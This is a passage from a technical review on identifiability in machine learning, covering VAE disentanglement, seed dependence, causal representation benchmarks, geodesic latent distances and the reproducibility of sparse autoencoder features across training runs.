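| Color-dSprites | 33% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 41% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 60% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 68% |

These shares depend on what is compared. One variant did poorly on Scream-dSprites, for example, which may be why the choice of variant matters so much there. On Cars3D, a lucky run with a bad penalty strength could often beat an unlucky run with a good penalty strength.

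Locatello and colleagues looked for ways to recognise the successful runs without labels. They tried several measures, including reconstruction error and the lower bound that VAEs maximise, but none was consistently related to disentanglement. They also tried choosing the variant and penalty strength on a labelled dataset and reusing them in new runs. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score also changed.

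The seed may affect the results because the model is non-identifiable and each run reaches a different but equally good solution, or because some runs stop at poor solutions. Fit and disentanglement were unrelated, as we would expect in the first case, but we can't tell from disentanglement scores which happened.

VAEs add random noise to each code during training, and for most variants, stronger penalties made the dimensions of these noisy codes less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the codes without the noise, and in three of the variants, including the β-VAE, stronger penalties made the dimensions of those codes more correlated. Better-disentangled codes also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed to learn a new task.

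Not all studies use a large number of seeds, even now. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes markedly different encodings from different seeds. It trains every model with ten seeds but reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error for each family of models, and it acknowledges that this shows the best case rather than the expected one. If Locatello and colleagues are right, the seed with the lowest reconstruction error may not be the one with the best disentanglement.

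### Why VAEs line up with the true factors at all

The latent axes of VAEs align with the true factors far more often than chance would suggest, even though a standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation. Given that symmetry, a VAE should be no more likely to learn the true axes than rotated ones.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification in the encoder. For each data point, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes. To make the computation easier, almost everyone restricts this Gaussian to a diagonal covariance matrix, so the uncertainty in one coordinate is independent of the uncertainty in the others. If the encoder could use any covariance matrix, rotating the codes and the decoder together would leave the training objective unchanged, but the diagonal restriction breaks this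 symmetry.

The school tests show how. In the account with two separate abilities, the loadings are 2 for verbal ability and 1 for arithmetic ability. If the encoder's noise has variances σ₁² and σ₂², it adds an average squared error of

4σ₁² + σ₂²

to the reconstructed scores. Training would like to make both variances tiny, but the KL term charges for precision. When the noise is small, this charge depends on the product σ₁²σ₂², so we can think of the product as a budget. Suppose it is 0.01. The best choice is to be precise about verbal ability, which has the larger effect, with σ₁² = 0.05 and σ₂² = 0.2. The error is then 0.4.

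In the rotated account, with a general ability and a leaning towards numbers, both factors affect the scores equally strongly, and the error is

2.5σ₁² + 2.5σ₂².

Favouring either factor gains nothing, so the best choice is 0.1 for both, which gives an error of 0.5. The two accounts have the same likelihood, but training is biased towards the one with separate abilities.

For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues analysed an approximation that holds when the encoder encodes each coordinate either precisely or not at all, which was true for over 90% of training in their experiments. They proved that, under this approximation, the noise pushes the decoder to move its output in perpendicular directions when different coordinates change. This is close to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them.

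They tested the explanation by removing the restriction to a diagonal covariance. On dSprites, a β-VAE with the usual diagonal covariance had a disentanglement score of 0.33 ± 0.15, compared with 0.12 ± 0.06 for one with a full covariance matrix and 0.09 ± 0.04 for an autoencoder with no noise. On artificial data with a linear decoder, the diagonal version scored 0.99 ± 0.01 and the full version 0.71 ± 0.31. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) found the same contrast on dSprites, where disentanglement broadly increased with β in the diagonal models but not in the full ones.

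So a VAE can have a nearly unique solution by accident. The uniqueness comes from an approximation that most people adopted for convenience, and a more accurate encoder would remove it. It is also unrelated to how the data arose. If a general ability and a leaning had produced the test scores instead, the scores would have the same distribution, and the VAE would still learn two separate abilities. If the two tests had equal variances, every rotation would give the same error, and the solution would not be nearly unique.

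On images, the alignment therefore depends on factors having different visual effects. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) uses this explanation to motivate a way of picking good runs without labels, and gives the example that moving a shape typically changes more pixels than resizing it. A dataset with small movements and large changes of size could reverse this. The accidental alignment is also not very reliable, since the random seed made a large difference in Locatello and colleagues' models even though all of them had diagonal encoders.

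### Correlated factors

In most of these datasets, the factors vary independently by design, but real factors seldom do. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that when the true factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its codes are entangled. They give the example of height and foot length. A disentangled model with an independent prior would generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, so it would fit the data worse than a model with one code for overall size and another for unusually large feet.

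This is worse than non-identifiability. In the twisted and rotated models, the true factors and the alternatives fit the data equally well. Here the alternatives fit better than the true factors because the model's assumption of independence is false, and more data would only strengthen the evidence against the true factors.

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much this matters. In one version of Shapes3D, they correlated the object's size with the viewing angle by sampling pairs of values close to a straight line. The table shows how entangled two factors are by their measure, averaged over 180 models per column. The first row of numbers is for the correlated pair and the second for a typical uncorrelated pair.

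| | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Typical other pair | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The models still separated weakly correlated factors fairly well. The effect was also smaller on other data. From no correlation to strong correlation, the entanglement of the chosen pair rose from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on images of a robot arm. In the strongly correlated Shapes3D data, even the model with the best DCI score had one code that varied along the line of correlation between the two factors and another that varied across it. Its overall score barely reflected this because it had separated all the other factors.

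*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that forcing the codes to be independent fails on correlated factors even when the model sees every label during training. Träuble and colleagues had more success with two other remedies. In one, they used just 100 labelled images to correct the two entangled codes after training, which lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 under strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under medium correlation. In the other, they trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, without labelling which one. These models often had perfect DCI scores whatever the correlation. Unlike single images, the pairs contain information about which factors can change separately.

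### A test on a real optical system

Simulated data can make a method look better than it is, particularly when the method's inventors wrote the simulator. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a physical tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarising filters in between. The five true factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The physics is simple, and an ordinary supervised network can recover all five factors from the images.

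Gamella and colleagues tested three methods of causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables that may influence one another. They chose the inputs to satisfy each method's assumptions about the factors, so they controlled everything except the optics and sensors. They then repeated each test with images and measurements from a noiseless simulator of the tunnel.

The first method, contrastive learning, uses datasets in which someone has intervened on each factor in turn. With 60,000 images and five random initialisations, its MCC was 0.891 ± 0.005 on the simulated images but only 0.285 ± 0.054 on the real ones. It also estimates a graph of which factors influence which, and this graph was very different each time on the real images. The theory behind the method can handle simple additive noise, but the implementation assumes there is no noise. The tunnel's noise is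 more complicated than additive noise because the lights flicker and the filters change how much the flicker matters. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise of this kind.

The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data as on the real data. CITRIS, which uses time series with known interventions, should produce codes that each predict their own factor and no other. On a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, its codes scored 0.092 ± 0.056 for their own factors on real data and 0.120 ± 0.068 on simulated data. The third method compares different measurements of the same state. It recovered the colours by comparing images with light-sensor readings, but failed to recover the filter angles by comparing images with angle-sensor readings, even though those sensors measure the angles almost directly.

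The contrastive method did well on simulated data, which suggests that it failed on the real system because it made a false assumption about that system. The failures of the other two methods are harder to explain. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the original papers' experiments, tried a wide range of settings and consulted the methods' inventors, but they could not rule out the choice of network or too little data as causes.

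### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *CausalVerse*, offer a larger and more realistic simulated test, with 24 scenes that include falling objects, robots and city traffic. They report both MCC and R², the share of the variation in the true factors that a predictor can recover from all the codes together. These are averages over three scenes made of still images:

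| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (sees the factors) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods kept most of the information about the factors but did not separate it into individual codes. The scenes break several of the methods' assumptions, so this is not quite a failure of the theory. The sufficient-change method, like the identifiable VAE (iVAE), needs many environments with different latent distributions, and these scenes had only four views. When Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. The contrastive and multiview methods are guaranteed to recover only groups of factors, so R² is a fairer score for them than MCC.

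Videos were harder, and five methods had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes. The iVAE scored 0.19 on both, compared with more than 0.95 in its original simulations. Chen and colleagues' tables don't show how scores varied across random seeds, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) does give the spread, over ten seeds, on older image datasets. The table compares the original FactorVAE with a more recent method, DisDiff-VQ, and the paper's own method:

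| Dataset and score | FactorVAE | DisDiff-VQ | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, FactorVAE score | 0.906 ± 0.052 | 0.976 ± 0.018 | 0.877 ± 0.089 |
| Cars3D, DCI | 0.161 ± 0.019 | 0.232 ± 0.019 | 0.365 ± 0.073 |
| Shapes3D, FactorVAE score | 0.840 ± 0.066 | 0.902 ± 0.043 | 0.975 ± 0.059 |
| Shapes3D, DCI | 0.611 ± 0.082 | 0.723 ± 0.013 | 0.837 ± 0.105 |

Results on Shapes3D have improved, but the newest method's scores still vary about as much between seeds as FactorVAE's did. On Cars3D, the best method depends on the score used. All three methods appear to nearly solve the dataset by the FactorVAE score but to do poorly by DCI.

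The datasets also limit what we can learn. Shapes3D has only 80 images that vary the object's hue and size while every other factor is held fixed. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) therefore introduces FactoShapes, which can generate any number of images from continuous factors. The paper also points out that orientation in dSprites means different things for different shapes. A square, for instance, looks the same after a quarter turn, so no encoder could recover its labelled orientation from the image.

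### What the scores leave out

A high score can be misleading even when the labels are sound. *Who Guards the Guardians?* tests the scores on codes built by hand, so the right answer is known. Pure noise had an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples, because with so many codes some will match a factor by chance. A model that kept only one of ten independent factors still had a perfect MCC, because the missing factors didn't lower the score.

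Correlated factors also inflate the MCC of entangled codes. Suppose each of two codes is a mixture of two factors in the ratio two to one. If the factors are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC is 0.99, although the codes are just as mixed. Correlation makes models more likely to entangle factors, and it also makes the entanglement harder to detect. R² doesn't have this problem, but it can't distinguish separated factors from rotated ones.

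Low scores can also be misleading. A model might store an angle as its sine and cosine, which is a sensible way to represent a circular quantity, but the MCC penalises this because neither code alone determines the angle.

A deeper problem is that someone has to decide what the true factors are. *Who Guards the Guardians?* describes an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A model that represents only temperature and current therefore captures as much information as one that represents all four, and which is better depends on what we want to use it for.

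The school tests illustrate the same point with a single trained model. Suppose one experimenter generates scores from two separate abilities and another generates them from a general ability and a leaning. A VAE with a diagonal encoder would learn the separate abilities both times. With very little noise, the first experimenter would report an MCC close to 1 and the second would report about 0.71. The two MCCs would differ only because the experimenters compare the learned latents with different true factors.

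Sometimes there is a good reason to prefer one choice of true factors over another. In the light tunnel, the brightness of the image depends on the difference between the two filter angles, so a code for that difference would be a natural description of the image. Gamella and colleagues count the two angles as the true factors because an experimenter can turn each filter without moving the other. For a photograph of a face, there are usually no such controls to justify the choice.

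## What changes when a generative model or sparse autoencoder is retrained

Researchers can test whether a result is reproducible even when they do not know the true latent factors. They train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and compare what the model learned each time.

Agreement between runs does not show that they are right. A VAE with a diagonal encoder would find two separate abilities behind the school test scores in every run, even if a general ability and a leaning had produced them. Disagreement is ambiguous too, because the model may be non-identifiable or some runs may have stopped at poor solutions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, separate these causes in a theorem about two runs, one of which trains on a random fraction of the other's data. As the data grow, the runs converge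 to the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

- Both runs have the same objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss on the whole population.
- Training gets ever closer to the best solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions for the population have the same features.

Only the last condition is identifiability. If two runs disagree, a condition has failed or there is too little data, and the disagreement alone does not show which. Comparing the training losses helps a little, because a run with a clearly higher loss than another has not reached the best solution. If the losses are equal, both runs may be optimal or stuck at equally poor solutions.

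### Maps of cells that move between runs

Syrota and colleagues trained a model twice from scratch on gene-expression data from the neocortex and plotted the cells' codes. The two plots had similar clusters, but the clusters were arranged differently, and the average distances between cell types changed significantly. A biologist could therefore learn from either plot that the cells form distinct groups, but not which groups are most alike. In a summary for non-specialists, Syrota and colleagues warn that two research teams using similar tools on the same dataset could reach very different conclusions.

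We would expect this if the model is non-identifiable, because twisting a Gaussian prior changes the distances between codes without changing the fit. But with only two maps, we cannot rule out that one run was worse.

### Distance along the decoded surface

Syrota and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance along the decoded surface. Suppose we move through the latent space from z₁ to z₂ along a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1. The decoded point f(γ(t)) then traces a path through data space. If J is the decoder's Jacobian, a small latent step dz moves the data by J dz, so the decoded path has length

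∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ JᵀJ γ′(t)) dt.

The geodesic distance between z₁ and z₂ is the length of the shortest such path. The matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, acts like the scale of a map, except that it can vary with place and direction. If J stretches the first coordinate by 3 and halves the second at some point, a step of 0.1 has length 0.3 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second.

The proof that equivalent models share this distance is short. Let A be the indeterminacy transformation from model a to model b, so that f_b(A(z)) = f_a(z). A path γ in model a then has a counterpart A(γ) in model b, and both decode to the same path in data space:

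f_b(A(γ(t))) = f_a(γ(t)).

The two paths therefore have the same length. Because A is invertible, every path between A(z₁) and A(z₂) corresponds to a path between z₁ and z₂, so the shortest paths also have equal lengths. By the same reasoning, angles, areas and volumes on the surface are also identifiable.

Some quantities computed from these distances can still be ambiguous. The average of a group of cells is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. On a ring-shaped surface, two cells on opposite sides have two such averages, one midway between them in each direction around the ring. All equivalent models have the same set of averages, but a program that returns only one may pick a different one each time. Geodesic distances also do not determine the latent axes, so we cannot use them to identify which coordinate tracks cell division.

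Straight-line distances between codes can be unique only if the decoded surface is flat. If these distances matched distances along the surface everywhere, JᵀJ would be the identity matrix at every point, and the latent space would be an undistorted map of the surface, which only flat surfaces have. The label on a tin can is flat in this sense because it peels off without stretching, but the Earth's surface is not, so every flat map of it distorts some distances.

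The surface must be flat, and the decoder must also cover it evenly. The codes are then determined up to shifts, rotations and reflections, but a decoder limited to flat surfaces may fit curved data poorly.

### Thirty retrained models

To test the theory, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 random pairs of test images in every model. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the distance across models divided by its mean. If all the models were exactly equivalent, this coefficient would be zero for geodesic distances.

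They did this for two kinds of model. The first had two latent coordinates and an injective decoder, and was trained on images of three handwritten digits from MNIST. The second was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent coordinates, trained on CelebA face photographs. Its decoder may not have been injective, but they checked that a small move in any latent direction always changed the image.

Geodesic distances varied less between runs than straight-line distances on both MNIST (t = −8.64) and CelebA (t = −22.33).

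The significance test, as printed, has its hypotheses reversed. Its null hypothesis is that geodesic distances vary less than straight-line ones, and Syrota and colleagues report p = 1.00 on both datasets as strong evidence for it. A p-value of 1.00 means only that the data give no reason to reject the null. The t-statistics still support their conclusion, since both p-values would be far below 0.001 under the opposite null hypothesis.

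Those p-values would still overstate the certainty, because the test assumes the 100 pairs are independent, although all the distances come from the same 30 models. The comparison may also favour geodesic distances. Syrota and colleagues computed them with an ensemble of eight decoders, and averaging over decoders could make any distance more stable. Also, if one run doubled all its codes, its straight-line distances would double too. This would count as variation in the coefficient, even though each cell or image would keep the same nearest neighbours.

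### The costs of geodesic distance

The first drawback is that we have to choose how to measure distance in data space. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units, which makes the choice easier. They add that their method compares only neighbouring points directly and sums the small steps along the surface. This helps less with photographs, where the usual choice is to compare images pixel by pixel. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that the latent distance inherits the limitations of the data distance it is based on. Comparing images by an ordinary classifier's features isn't a safe alternative, because such classifiers can react strongly to tiny changes in an image.

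The second drawback is the computation required. A straight-line distance takes one subtraction per coordinate, while a geodesic distance requires an iterative search for the shortest path. A dataset of 50,000 cells has about 1.25 billion pairs, so computing all of their geodesic distances would take a lot of computing time. However, the method works on a model that has already been trained, so the training does not have to change.

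The theorem also assumes that the decoders are injective and produce the same surface. Normalising flows, which build the decoder from invertible steps, are injective by design, but an ordinary VAE's decoder may map distant codes to the same data point. The CelebA result suggests that geodesic distances can be more stable even without a guarantee of injectivity. Real runs also learn slightly different surfaces, and the theorem gives no bound on how much the distances then differ.

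In a follow-up paper, *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) extend the result to models with different architectures, loss functions and training data, provided that each model gives smooth, one-to-one coordinates for the same underlying surface. They use geodesic distances to match the latent spaces of two single-cell models trained on entirely different cells, a case where straight-line distances fail. The match is unique only if the data distribution has no symmetry. If the data were spread evenly over a sphere, for instance, any rotation would preserve all the distances. Syrota and colleagues prove that almost any small change to a symmetric distribution can break its symmetries, although a nearly symmetric one could still be hard to align from a finite sample.

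### Sparse autoencoders

Seed dependence has become a practical problem in interpretability research, which tries to explain the internal workings of neural networks. When a language model processes a word or word fragment (a token), each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number in this list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

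z = TopK(W(x − b) + c), x̂ = Dz + b.

Here x is the list of activations, W is the encoder matrix, and b and c are constant offsets. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and a feature is one of these directions together with its activation in z. Training minimises the squared error between x and the reconstruction x̂. A typical SAE might describe 768 activations with 4,096 features, of which only 40 are active for any one token. An older design uses ReLU units and penalises the sum of the activations in z (an L1 penalty) instead of fixing k.

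One feature might be active on adverbs of frequency and another on percent signs. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check for dangerous behaviour such as lying. This assumes that the activations have one correct decomposition and that training finds it.

An SAE usually has no prior or noise model, so the ordinary definition of identifiability does not apply directly. But the same ambiguities arise. Reordering the features does not change the reconstruction, and other sets of directions might reconstruct the activations equally well.

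### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much SAEs depend on the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, but they are far more similar than chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

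Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with about 33,000 features, on the small language model Pythia-160M and found that they shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

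Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying where the feature was active. The feature's similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, features found in more runs had better explanations.

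Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose added features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss function, but we cannot tell from the overlap figures whether the cause is this optimisation problem or non-identifiability.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data, comparing SAEs trained on up to 50 million sets of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives results for the language model Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and a strict match also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7.

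| Training activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction does not imply that the features are stable. The improvement with more data suggests that the low match rates at 5 million are not due to non-identifiability alone, since more data cannot distinguish between solutions that fit exactly equally well. The match rates may overstate how reproducible the features are, because two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same weights.

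### A definition of identifiability for sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, define what it would mean for an SAE to be identifiable. Suppose that two independent runs with unlimited data produce encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if there is a single reordering Π of the features, possibly with changes of sign, such that

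‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D.

The two runs must therefore agree on both the dictionary and its features' activations. Any two runs with bounded values meet the definition if the tolerances ε are large enough, so the definition is informative only when they are small. Hyvärinen and colleagues treat identifiability as a property of the model alone, but this definition applies to the results of training, so a badly optimised SAE can fail it even if the best solution is unique.

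Nelson and colleagues describe three obstacles. The first is that TopK and ReLU SAEs normally allow only positive activations. The dictionary therefore needs two features to represent a direction and its opposite, which wastes capacity and puts the model outside the standard theory. AbsTopK remedies this by keeping the k values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative.

The second obstacle is the dictionary. Even when all runs learn the same one, it may allow several sparse descriptions of the same activations. Suppose it contains the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), with two features active at a time. Then the activations (2, 1) have at least two exact descriptions:

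(2, 1) = 2d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + 1.41d₃.

Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. For example, one encoder could activate features 1 and 2 on an input where the other activates features 1 and 3. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that every trained SAE has one.

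A condition from signal processing, the restricted isometry property, rules out these alternatives. It requires every sparse code z to satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ, which means that any small set of features must be close to perpendicular. In the example, the two codes are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41), so their difference is (1, 1, −1.41). Its squared length is 4, but D maps it to zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1. Checking every combination of features is infeasible for a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for features that are active in a pair of real inputs, and they add a training penalty that encourages it.

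The third obstacle is the encoder. Finding the best sparse code is a hard search problem, and one matrix multiplication followed by TopK may be too simple to solve it. Their multistep encoder refines its sparse code five times.

They prove that if two SAEs satisfy the relaxed condition and reconstruct their inputs accurately, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree. The proof also requires sufficiently varied data. For example, no two features can always occur together. The table shows the results as they added the three remedies in turn. Code overlap is the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

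| Version | Code overlap, synthetic data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 | 0.524 |
| With dictionary penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 | 0.356 |

Together, the three remedies almost solve the problem on synthetic data. On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK alone produced the most agreement between runs. With 40 active features per token, an overlap of 0.398 means about 23 shared features, and 0.631 means about 31. Adding the multistep encoder gave the most accurate reconstruction of the activations, but the runs agreed less than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier for the version with the multistep encoder.

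The more stable features were not more useful for every purpose. In a test that switched off features to remove a misleading correlation, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK because, when activations cannot be negative, zero clearly means that a concept is absent.

### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

With only two runs, we cannot tell a feature that usually reappears from one that rarely does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of those runs contained a match and unstable if at most 5% did. In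 their main set-up, 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

The shares depended on the type of SAE. JumpReLU, in the last row, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Type | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
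| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the last TopK version and had about a third as many unstable features, but it used more active features per token.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and were more likely to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for the difference in frequency by switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but switching off the unstable ones still affected reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less.

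With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Too little data is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining 8%, though training could still be settling into different local optima.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features are different choices of axes for the same region, much like rotated factors in factor analysis. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs found broadly the same plane.

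In GPT-2, the subspace occupied by one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as for that run's own. But these subspaces were large, with an effective dimension 59–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, 59–65% would be roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction, so some overlap between runs is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises from a shared subspace.

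As a remedy, they also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features most likely to reappear as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and few of its features were unstable. This method requires training several SAEs first. Because it selects features that agree across runs, it does not show that any training objective has a unique solution.

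Another approach uses less compute by predicting stability from a single run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. The share of stable features was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. The last figure is so low partly because almost four-fifths of the features at that setting were rarely or never active.

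At 64 active features, a predictor using six simple statistics from one run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a predictor using only how often each feature was active. The test excluded features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which makes the task easier.

The best single predictor of a feature's stability was how close its direction was to those of its ten nearest neighbours. Lim and colleagues had expected features in crowded regions to be less stable, since there would be more room to rotate them, but these features were more stable. A crowded feature might have matched a nearby direction in another run without being the same feature, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched features were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so the stable features do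 seem to be the same across runs. This does not conflict with the shared-subspace explanation, which concerns the unstable features.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed, so their comparisons tested only the effect of different starting weights. Lim and colleagues say that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. Changing the order as well could therefore reduce the overlap.

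### When a feature counts as a unit of the network

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a network's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the network really uses. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that reveal different mechanisms cannot both be correct, but this is too strong if the SAEs only use different axes for the same subspace. Both can then describe the activations accurately, just as two rotated sets of factors can describe the same test scores. But there is no more reason to treat one set of axes as the network's own units than the other.

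A feature can have a convincing explanation and still be unstable across training seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic explanations of the resulting features could still score well, but almost none of the features were stable across seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error.

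A feature that appears in every training run can still misrepresent the network. Suppose that a network has two separate units, with directions d₁ and d₂, that are always active together and equally strongly. Their contribution to the activations is always a multiple of d₁ + d₂, so an SAE can represent both with one of its k active features instead of two. Every run could learn this combined feature and miss that there are two units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. A feature can also be stable across seeds but depend on the number of features in the SAE, which is another arbitrary choice. Paulo and Belrose cite work in which one feature of a small SAE became several more specific features in a larger one.

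An unstable feature may still reflect something real, such as a rare pattern that an SAE with limited capacity learns in only some runs. If the feature belongs to a reproducible subspace, a researcher can make claims about the subspace as a whole, for example that it carries information about word fragments. The researcher would need evidence from outside the SAE to claim that one direction within it is the network's detector for a certain fragment.

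## Whether classifiers and language models with equal outputs share a representation

The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on its random seed even when the underlying language model stays the same. Retraining the language model would change its activations too. However, if two models make exactly the same predictions and a condition on their outputs holds, their last-layer representations are the same up to a linear map. If the predictions are only nearly equal, the representations can be completely different.

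### The last layer as a latent variable

Most classifiers and language models compute their output probabilities in the same way. The network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), called the embedding. Each possible output y, such as a class label or the next token, has its own list of M numbers, g(y), called the unembedding. The model's probability for y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

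where the dot stands for the dot product. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that this family includes ordinary supervised classifiers, the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and several methods that learn from unlabelled images. In GPT-2, x is the text so far, f is the whole network up to its last linear layer, and g is a table with one row for each token.

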